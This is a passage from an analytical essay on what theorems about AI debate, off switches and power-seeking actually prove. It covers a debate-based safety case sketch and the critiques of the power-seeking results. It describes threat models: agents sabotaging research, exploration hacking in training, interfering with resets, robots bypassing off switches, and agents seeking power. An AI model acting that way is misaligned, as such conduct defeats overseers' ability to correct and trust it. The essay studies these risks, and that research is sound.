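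Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A programmer's mistake can survive verification only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to conceal it. Two independent mistakes will usually conflict instead, as Cryspen's correct code for ML-KEM conflicted with its faulty specification. But somebody has to run the checker to find the conflict.

More recent experience also suggests that proofs help. Bhargavan reports on HACL*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which was only about 1,800 lines long. Bhargavan helped develop HACL*, but its wide use has given other people many opportunities to find bugs.

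Another test gives weaker support. *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2* (bshastry, 2026) compared a partly verified implementation of ML-KEM with other implementations in about 181 million calls and found no disagreements. This is good evidence that the implementation is correct, but it doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, since code without proofs can pass the same test.

The studies support only the conclusion that verification makes some kinds of bug much less likely in the part of a system it covers, so engineers can spend more time on the rest. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, describe proofs as "qualified guarantees" and compare the proofs' assumptions to the fine print in an insurance policy. According to an explanation they quote of the proofs about seL4, the core of an operating system, verification took 7,500 lines of code "out of the equation" and left attackers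 to look for false assumptions.

A machine-checked proof helps readers only if they know what its theorem covers. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Some of those pages may have been rejecting the description, as the seL4 project's own FAQ does. The theorem itself is hard to understand, even for experts. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. A regulator with less training would probably need longer.

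## How much of a safety case built on AI debate do the theorems support?

In May 2025, Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published their safety case sketch for a system trained through AI debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer before a weaker judge and receive rewards that depend on the verdict. They call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques", so the sketch is not an example of unearned credibility. But because it states its conditions openly, readers can see which ones a careless summary would leave out.

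In the sketch, a company uses an AI agent for AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does one or two weeks' worth of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research in ways the staff cannot detect, for example by faking data. To prevent this, the company uses debate to train the agent to give correct answers, and continues the training while the agent works.

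### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method and proved a theorem about what it could achieve in principle. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million.

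Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her false total of 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Alice can win only by giving the right total at the start.

The theorem generalises this idea to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. For any such problem, there is a fast judging procedure that leads to the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. This class includes many problems that the judge could never solve alone.

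Irving and colleagues call their arguments from complexity theory "analogies only". They don't expect practical training to produce systems that can solve every problem in PSPACE, and they say that only evidence can settle whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise AI systems on all these problems. It argues that research on supervision should focus on learning, which the theorem leaves out by assuming perfect play.

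The assumption of unlimited computing power also hides a serious problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that x is not prime, so both know that one of the 1,000 claims is false. But her opponent, Bob, has to identify the false claim to win, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factor. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

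### Debaters with realistic limits

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making one debater write out every step. The other debater then points to one step that looks wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

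This protection holds only if Alice can produce a complete argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end, and some correct answers may have no such argument. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open whether their results extend to judges who answer some questions wrongly.

Buhl and colleagues had a newer method in mind, prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished when their sketch appeared. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how it works:

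1. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks the argument for the answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for human judgement.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the large-number example, he can give each range a 0.1% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will almost certainly pick a range where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, and will earn almost nothing.

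The main result about accuracy concerns an equilibrium in which Alice chooses the best strategy available, given that Bob will respond as well as possible. It says that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if three conditions hold:

- Alice could correctly answer every subclaim that might come up.
- Alice's arguments are stable, which means roughly that small errors about subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion.
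- Training has brought both debaters very close to the equilibrium.

The theorem represents human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the debaters and the judge can consult, and defines the correct answer as the one that a full check using this oracle would support. If people consistently misjudge some kind of evidence, Alice can satisfy the theorem by being wrong in the same way.

### How strict the stability assumption is

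Suppose each subclaim in an argument has a probability of at most δ of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρδ of being wrong, however the errors in the subclaims are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. In the worst case, a quarter of the supporting studies are always wrong, but which ones varies, so each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails. The conclusion's chance of failing is then four times each supporting study's chance of being wrong, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4.

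A mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps is far less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps can be wrong at once, the proof is certain to contain an error, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and save prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. But nobody has shown what proportion of questions in AI research have stable arguments.

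The theorem is also very demanding about how often its conditions hold. For an error rate of 1%, ε has to be 0.002. If ρ is 4 and the debate goes five levels deep, the theorem allows the arguments to be unstable on at most a fraction

ε / ρ⁶ = 0.002 / 4096

of questions, or about one in two million. Alice's ability to answer every subclaim must be just as reliable. Training must also bring each debater's average reward to within about 0.0000005 of the best possible, when the last round alone can be worth up to 1. A real system might do well without meeting these conditions, but the theorem would not be the reason.

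Part of the result holds without stability. Whatever strategy Alice uses, a good enough estimator can keep Alice's average reward below a limit that falls as Alice's error rate rises. A developer could therefore infer that most of Alice's answers were right if Alice's average reward were high and Bob were playing well. But for the same values of ρ and depth, the limits for error rates of 0% and 10% differ by only about 0.00002, so the developer would have to measure the average reward very precisely.

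This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when it is correct, so debate fails to endorse some true answers but does not reward false ones. That is reassuring only if the company discards answers that debate has not endorsed, and it doesn't support a claim that the system is usually right.

The proof also doesn't show how to train a good Bob. It constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that needs to know the right answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find one. Bob's strategy may use far more computation than Alice's. The bound on its size grows with the square of a ratio that is 4096/0.002 in the example above, which gives a factor of about four trillion.

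An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given others, but the proof needed a condition on the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became authors of the paper. The current version dates from July 2026. A developer who had cited the preprint for the proof missing from the sketch would have relied on a faulty theorem.

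*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the guarantees of prover-estimator debate hold only on average, and presents a simpler method with worst-case guarantees. The new method still requires stability and covers exactly the same class of problems.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. They show that a single system can sometimes convince a judge without an opponent. One of their two approaches has a requirement that closely resembles stability: the final answer must stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. They argue that this is natural because an answer that depends on every fallible judgement being right would not mean much. This is a good reason to prefer stable arguments, but it is not evidence that they exist for the questions a company wants to ask.

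### Twenty million judgements for one step

The 2023 theorem about doubly-efficient debate is far from practice, even though its assumptions seem reasonable. This version of the theorem treats human judgement as random because people don't all give the same answer to a question of judgement. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine. She excludes a study because of a flaw in its method and says that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge asks many people and compares the result with Alice's estimate.

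The number of people depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement. If the probability of a "yes" to each question changes by at most δ, the probability that the final answer is "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The method sets

d = 150K (rounded up) and r = 192 × d² × log 100,

where r is the number of samples the judge takes and log is the natural logarithm. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million.

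The judge can directly check a disputed step that is mechanical, such as adding two numbers. But when the step is a question that people have to answer, each sample is a human judgement. At one minute per judgement, settling a single dispute would take about 330,000 hours, or roughly 165 years of full-time work.

The judge needs 20 million samples because it has to notice if Alice's figure is wrong by a fraction of a percentage point. But the constants in the method are not optimised. The theorem is only that the number of judgements grows no faster than K², and a machine-checked version of it uses different constants. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, would give the judge the same accuracy with a sixth as many samples, about 3.3 million. The 20 million figure therefore comes from the choice of a convenient proof and is not the number of judgements debate actually needs. Still, a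 reader who sees only that debate needs a "constant" amount of human judgement could easily think this means about a dozen questions.

A more recent paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts the bits of a debate that the judge has to read and gets a much smaller number. Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a calculation, Bob gives the location of a mistake, and the judge reads that location and checks that step. A calculation with a million steps has about 2²⁰ possible locations, so the judge needs to read only about 20 bits to locate the step and three more to check it.

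The conclusion that a judge needs only about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem, is slightly too strong. For harder problems, the number of queries depends on how long it would take to judge the whole debate. If that took a trillion steps, the theorem would guarantee that about 43 queries are enough, which is still very few.

The figures of 20 and 20 million measure different things. The 2026 theorem counts the bits the judge reads, whereas the 2023 method may need a whole survey to settle one uncertain judgement. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads exact bits and never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, questions about human values and tests with real language models as open problems. Their result strengthens the argument that debate can direct a judge's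 attention efficiently, but it doesn't fill any of the gaps in the safety case.

### The four key claims

Buhl and colleagues divide their safety case into four key claims. The table lists what each claim depends on and what kind of support the sketch offers for it. Since the company and its system are hypothetical, a developer would still have to carry out most of the experiments.

| Key claim | What it depends on | Support |
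|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | Good debaters can exist within realistic computing limits | Theorem |
| | Training has stopped improving the debaters | Experiment |
| | Training can find the best strategies in a reasonable time | Judgement |
| | Holding back during training is the main thing that could prevent this | Missing |
| | The system has not held back | Missing |
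| 2. A system that plays well is mostly correct | Debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive argument | Theorem |
| | An exhaustive argument would lead to the truth | Judgement |
| | Human judges make few systematic errors | Experiment |
| | AI systems that stand in for human judges imitate them well | Experiment |
| | Small changes in probabilities do not alter the answers | Missing |
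| | Nothing else is likely to go wrong | Judgement |
| 3. The error rate stays low during use | Continued training works as planned | Experiment |
| 4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | The developer has considered every route to harm | Judgement |
| | Sabotage requires many bad actions | Judgement |
| | The system is very unlikely to take that many | Theorem |

The safety case needs all fifteen items, and theorems support three of them. One of those three is only a calculation from an error rate that the other items have to establish.

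A little theory supports some of the judgements. Buhl and colleagues note, for example, that fast methods exist for finding equilibria in games small enough that every strategy can be listed in a table. They call this weak evidence, because debate between language models is not such a game. They also suspect that turning what a model knows from experience into explicit arguments could require enormous debates.

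### Has training left something out?

The company can see that a debater's rewards have stopped rising, but not whether the debater has found its best strategy or avoided one that would have earned more. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) defines exploration hacking as a system strategically changing what it tries during training to influence the result. For instance, Bob might know a winning counterargument but never use it, so that training never reinforces it. Rewards would then level off just as they do at an equilibrium.

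The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the system has not left highly rewarded behaviour untried. Buhl and colleagues say that they don't know how to obtain robust guarantees and call this a "major gap". One of several approaches they suggest is to keep Alice's strategy fixed and continue to train Bob to find weaknesses in it. If Alice's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence against exploration hacking. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They strongly expect that a solution will need new techniques for looking inside the model.

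Some researchers are optimistic about solving exploration hacking, partly because the problem is well defined. A developer would only have to decide whether the system could have earned much more reward, not whether it is "scheming". But more exploration helps only if the rewards are right, because under a flawed judge it could teach the system better ways to deceive that judge.

Exploration hacking may not be the only obstacle. Training could get stuck at a mediocre strategy without any strategic behaviour by the system, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence against this. They describe their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger as mostly a hunch and leave its evidence box blank. The only other evidence box they leave blank is the one for stability. The later theorem about prover-estimator debate assumes stability, so it provides no evidence for it.

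### Can the judges be trusted?

Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates. Systematic mistakes are worse, because training rewards the system for exploiting them. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human judgements will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. A developer could hold trial debates on mathematical questions and compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well in mathematics may still be biased when they judge research whose results nobody can check.

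Judges could also be right about everything they see and still endorse a false conclusion. Alice might use a term in different senses in different subclaims. Since a judge sees only the last subclaim in a debate, nobody would notice the switch. Some forms of debate let Bob question separate copies of Alice and expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

Human time is expensive, so the sketch assumes that AI models will imitate human judges in most debates. The safety case therefore also depends on the imitation being accurate on the arguments that debaters learn to make, and on the models not deliberately misrepresenting human judgement. If AI judges respond to debate differently from people, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports for weaker models, evidence that debate helps people does not automatically apply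 to training with AI judges.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In a test by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple image classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. According to Buhl and colleagues, later studies found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when both had much the same information. The company in the sketch may be closer to the second case, because its staff could read the agent's evidence but might not understand it.

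*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, when AI models provide the training feedback, debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend. This supports the general idea behind the sketch, but it doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium in the theorems.

### When are a few errors acceptable?

Even a system that is right 99% of the time could be dangerous if one mistake were enough to cause a disaster. The sketch therefore applies only where the stakes are low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The work itself may still be very important. Buhl and colleagues think this condition could hold for an early system doing research in an isolated data centre, but probably not for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

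Continued training depends on the same condition. The company uses debate to evaluate everything the agent does and updates the agent at regular intervals. If the agent starts to behave differently in use, training should correct it, but only after it has taken some bad actions.

The agent could do harm by sabotaging research, hiding malicious code in its output or escaping from the data centre. The sketch develops the argument only for sabotage. Before the company uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates whether the paper is sound, and the paper must pass several of these debates. Repeating the debate would give little protection against a false paper that appealed to a bias all the judges shared.

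A correct verdict also does not guarantee that the whole exchange is harmless. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that it does not determine what else a debate conveys.

### From an error rate to a probability of harm

The last step in the sketch is a calculation, which Buhl and colleagues call straightforward to support given the error rate, the number of actions in a run and the number of bad actions that sabotage requires. They don't work an example, but doing so shows how much the result depends on an easily missed assumption.

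Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires at least 50 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is 10. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the number of bad actions follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of 50 or more is about 8 × 10⁻²⁰.

Without independence, the average guarantees much less. Markov's inequality states that, for a quantity that cannot be negative,

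P(X ≥ a) ≤ (average of X) / a.

The bound here is 10/50, or 20%. No better guarantee is possible from the average alone, because an agent with a 1% average error rate could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take 50 bad actions in the fifth.

The independence assumption therefore reduces the probability of harm from 20% to almost nothing. The assumption can fail even if the agent isn't scheming. Suppose the error rate is 5% in one run out of a thousand, perhaps because of an unusual topic, and just under 1% in the others. About half of these 5% runs would contain at least 50 bad actions, so the probability of harm in a given run would be about one in 2,000. That is thousands of trillions of times higher than the figure for independent errors, although the average error rate is the same.

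Buhl and colleagues cannot assume that the agent's errors are independent, because they suppose, to be cautious, that the agent is scheming and places its errors where the judges will miss them. A developer who knows only the average error rate would need it to be at most one bad action in 20 million to limit the probability of sabotage to one in a million per run.

A limit on each run would be much more useful than an average. If the agent could never take more than 10 bad actions in a run, it could not reach 50. But the accuracy theorem for prover-estimator debate averages over questions, so it provides no such limit. The newer method with worst-case guarantees might allow errors to cluster less, if training could get close enough to its equilibrium.

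Even a limit on each run would work only if the runs were isolated. Otherwise, an agent that took 10 harmful actions in each of five runs could still reach a total of 50. The company resets the data centre to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate copies might also coordinate without communicating, because they come from the same model and may reason the same way.

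### Two summaries of the same sketch

A summary that drops the conditions might read:

> Researchers have proved that AI debate rewards honesty. A system trained this way makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, and continued training keeps its error rate low. At that rate, it cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Most of this closely follows the sketch's four key claims, but Buhl and colleagues present them as claims that a developer would have to defend, not as results. A faithful summary would be longer:

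Researchers have proved that, in one form of debate, a system gives almost the same answers as an exhaustive check by human judges would if it is very close to its best strategy, can answer every subclaim, and makes stable arguments. Nobody yet knows how to show that training has brought a system this close to its best strategy, how many research questions have stable arguments, or whether the judges' systematic errors are small enough. Even if the error rate is low, the safety argument works only where harm takes many bad actions and something prevents those actions from clustering in one run or adding up over several. The researchers do not think current techniques can make this a strong argument for safety.

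## Have alignment theorems been cited for more than they prove?

The careless summary of the debate sketch is made up, but OpenAI did something similar in 2023 when it mentioned a result about power-seeking AI without most of its conditions. OpenAI cited the result as a reason for caution, so the omission did not make its system look safer than it was. Researchers have been more careful with another well-known result, about when a machine would let people switch it off.

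### The off-switch game

A machine cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so whatever the goal, it may have a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple model to study when this reason disappears. In the model, a robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know whether the action would help or harm that person. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

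Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth 10 to the human and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's true value and always makes the better choice, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

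Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a human like this, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, because the human's decision gives it useful information.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

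which beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. That is also the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans towards acting, it defers only to a human who errs less often than it expects to err itself. A robot that was 95% sure of its plan would bypass the switch if it thought the human was wrong more than 5% of the time.

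Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a subtler kind of error, in which the human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. They don't think the robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against simply making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

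"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that machines will be safer if designers leave them suitably uncertain about their goals. This goes further than its theorem, which covers a single decision in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. It also leaves for later work the case where the robot's model is wrong.

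### A machine with a sign error

Within a year, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined that question with a series of small games. A machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to a human, and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half the cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case applies. The machine's programmers have a 90% chance of having described the human's values correctly. Otherwise, a sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at 54.

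The faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, so nothing the human says can make it rate the safe action higher. It causes a disaster in 5% of all games, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's average payoff is negative whatever advice they give.

Carey then adds an off switch that works partway along the risky path. The table shows how different designs perform.

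| Design | What the faulty machine does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores the switch | Negative |
| Engineers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Obedience is hard-coded, but there is a route around the switch | Takes that route | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound machine also does | 0 |
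| The same, with a reward that only makes up for what shutdown costs the machine; the detour costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same compensation; the detour pays a little | Takes the detour | Negative |

None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the machine has correct beliefs about the human's preferences, given what it has observed. But Carey points out that people need a shutdown button for when every other assurance has failed. A developer who cited the theorem as evidence that an off switch works would be assuming away some of the errors the switch is meant to handle.

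Carey would prefer a guarantee that assumes less, such as only that one small, verified module works correctly. An engineer has a much better chance of checking one module than everything a machine believes about human values.

In the original game, overconfidence alone can also remove the robot's incentive to defer, even without a sign error. Suppose the human errs 1% of the time and the robot is 99.9% sure that its action is good. The robot estimates that acting at once is worth 9.98 and waiting is worth 9.89, so it bypasses the switch. If the true chance of a good outcome is only 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.9.

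Carey chose the 10% chance of a fault and the loss of 50 to illustrate a point. The games show that the incentive to obey can vanish, but not how often this would happen in real systems.

The off-switch game belongs to a wider approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that people's actions reveal what they want only if they act somewhat rationally, and that a naive version of the approach could infer the wrong preferences. It also reports a result that a machine can learn nothing about people's preferences from their behaviour without some assumption about how they are irrational. Neither the review nor Carey treats the work on CIRL as showing that AI systems will accept shutdown.

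### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reach a gloomier conclusion about shutdown in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a fixed reward for being in each one. The agent can see which state it is in and always follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Its power in a state is roughly how much reward it could earn from there, on average across many possible reward functions. States that leave more options open usually give it more power.

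In a simplified version of their example, an agent can either shut down forever or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. It cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four final states, one to each. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. With 99 rooms, staying on would be optimal for 99% of assignments.

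Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. To define "most", they take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one action leads to a set of final states that contains a copy of the set another action leads to, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although most of them are unrelated to the game's normal score.

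The theorem does not determine which reward functions people will use, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some shuffles are much more likely than others. They also say that agents in most real tasks cannot observe everything, that trained agents are rarely optimal, and that seeking power is sometimes a detour. They do not yet understand formally whether agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

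Some of the wording in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is less careful. The paper says that agents of the kind it studies "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". "Generally" can only refer to a count of reward functions, but a reader could easily take it as a forecast about real AI systems. The paper also conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and a hurried reader might not notice that this is labelled as a conjecture.

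Turner later extended the results beyond optimal agents to many kinds of decision-maker that a designer can redirect towards different outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

### Counting sheep

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much these theorems contribute to the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes between finding something useful and being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would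 be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if we assume very little about an AI system's designers, we can expect the system to favour only a few things, such as keeping its options open and preserving its current goals. Avoiding shutdown fits this list fairly well, but disempowering humanity may not. Gallow notes that disempowering humanity could even reduce the system's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

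In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds a thought experiment that challenges the counting itself. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 300 states, and the alternative is still to settle in one of three rooms. The best of the 303 final states is then in Dreamland for 300 of every 303 reward assignments, or about 99%. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, nearly all agents should now choose to enter Dreamland and stay there.

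That conclusion, if right, gives developers an easy way to make AI systems safe. If it is wrong, presumably because a sensible agent would treat 300 ways of counting sheep as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The original prediction has the same weakness, since it also depended on how many states the modeller included on each side. Graydon and Holloway found a similar problem with confidence calculations, where merging 19 hazards into one changed the result even though the system stayed the same.

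A defender of the theorems could answer, plausibly, that the outcomes available to a working AI system differ in ways that matter to its goals, while the states in Dreamland do not. This answer adds an assumption about what AI systems will value, and the theorems seemed impressive partly because they relied on so few assumptions.

Thorstad also objects to treating the shuffles as equally likely. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but he didn't have an even chance of becoming that person, because his upbringing made his actual values far more likely. Training could do the same for an AI system. Turner and colleagues had largely conceded this point when they mentioned designers' intentions, so the remaining disagreement is about how reliably training produces the intended values, which the theorem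 does not address.

Thorstad's reassurances are weaker than his criticisms. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act with real tools and a real goal.

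### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-4

A power-seeking result also appears in a developer's safety document. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the model's risks and the tests it went through. In a section on risky behaviour that might emerge in more powerful models, OpenAI states that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents".

The first half of this sentence closely matches the theorem by Turner and colleagues, and the second half resembles Turner's later extension. But OpenAI does not explain that "most" refers to a count of shuffled rewards, or that the environment has to offer more options after one choice than after another. It also does not say whether the result applies to language models. A specialist might infer some of this from the word "optimal", but other readers would probably conclude that most AI systems are likely to seek power,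 which nobody has proved.

The mistake had limited consequences, because OpenAI did not use the theorem to judge GPT-4. It gave the theorem as one reason for testing, alongside the informal argument that a system will fail at its goal if it cannot survive or gather enough resources. OpenAI then gave early versions of the model to an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, which found in preliminary tests that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI disclosed that the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. These limits matter much more for judging whether GPT-4 was safe than anything missing from the sentence about theorems.

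An overstated warning can still do harm, for example by diverting effort from more likely dangers, but in this case it encouraged a company to run more tests. A company that overstated a theorem as evidence of safety could instead decide that some tests were unnecessary.

None of these episodes involves a regulator, and the only developer involved overstated a danger. The fear that a developer will cite a theorem as proof that an AI system is safe, and that a regulator will accept it, is therefore still a prediction. VIPER and OCB2 are reasons to take it seriously, because companies, a government laboratory and a standards committee all put too much trust in proofs about much simpler technology.

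### Turner's second thoughts

Turner has since become one of the theorems' harshest critics. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner calls both power-seeking papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets thousands of hours of misdirected work on them.

One of Turner's reasons is that "reward" means something different in modern training. The theorems describe agents that choose whatever earns the most reward. In modern training, according to Turner, reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network. A network trained this way may behave well without pursuing reward at all, just as a person raised on praise may end up valuing honesty more than praise. If so, the condition in Turner's thesis fails, and the theorems do not describe the trained system.

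Turner's other reason is that counting possibilities is a bad way to predict what training will produce. Turner borrows an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a neural network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs, including numbers with leading zeros, and the network sees only some of them in training. A huge number of functions give the right answer for every pair it has seen, and almost all of them give wrong answers for most of the others. Judging by the number of functions alone, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but real networks learn to add.

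Turner worries that people were asking for new laws in Washington on the basis of unsound arguments. Thorstad mentions the British government's 2023 summit and California's bill SB 1047, and says that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument. But neither identifies a policy proposal that relied on the power-seeking theorems. Advocates may well have overstated the theorems, but these complaints are not evidence that they did.

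The criticisms also don't show that power-seeking is unlikely. Turner's essay sets aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a reader asked about training AI systems for a very long time to pursue outcomes in many environments, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. Developers now train many systems to act as agents, so the danger may be real even if the theorems are poor evidence for it.

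Turner still supports rules that would trigger specific countermeasures if AI systems were observed seeking power. Such rules would depend on what the systems do in tests, so they would make sense whether or not the theorems apply.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proof to play a much larger role. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that AI systems may soon be as critical to safety as power plants and other infrastructure, and should then have to meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show, with evidence that justifies high confidence, that their systems are safe.

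The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. For a warehouse robot, the world model might describe the floor and how people move on it, and the specification might require the robot to stay at least a metre away from everyone. The verifier would check a proof that the robot always keeps that distance in the model.

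If the world model assumes that people walk upright at normal speeds, the proof doesn't cover a worker who falls off a ladder in front of the robot. The verifier can check only whether the derivation is correct. The proof applies to the real world only if the world model is accurate and the specification captures what people mean by safety. The framework at least makes both conditions visible, which is better than a company just writing "proved".

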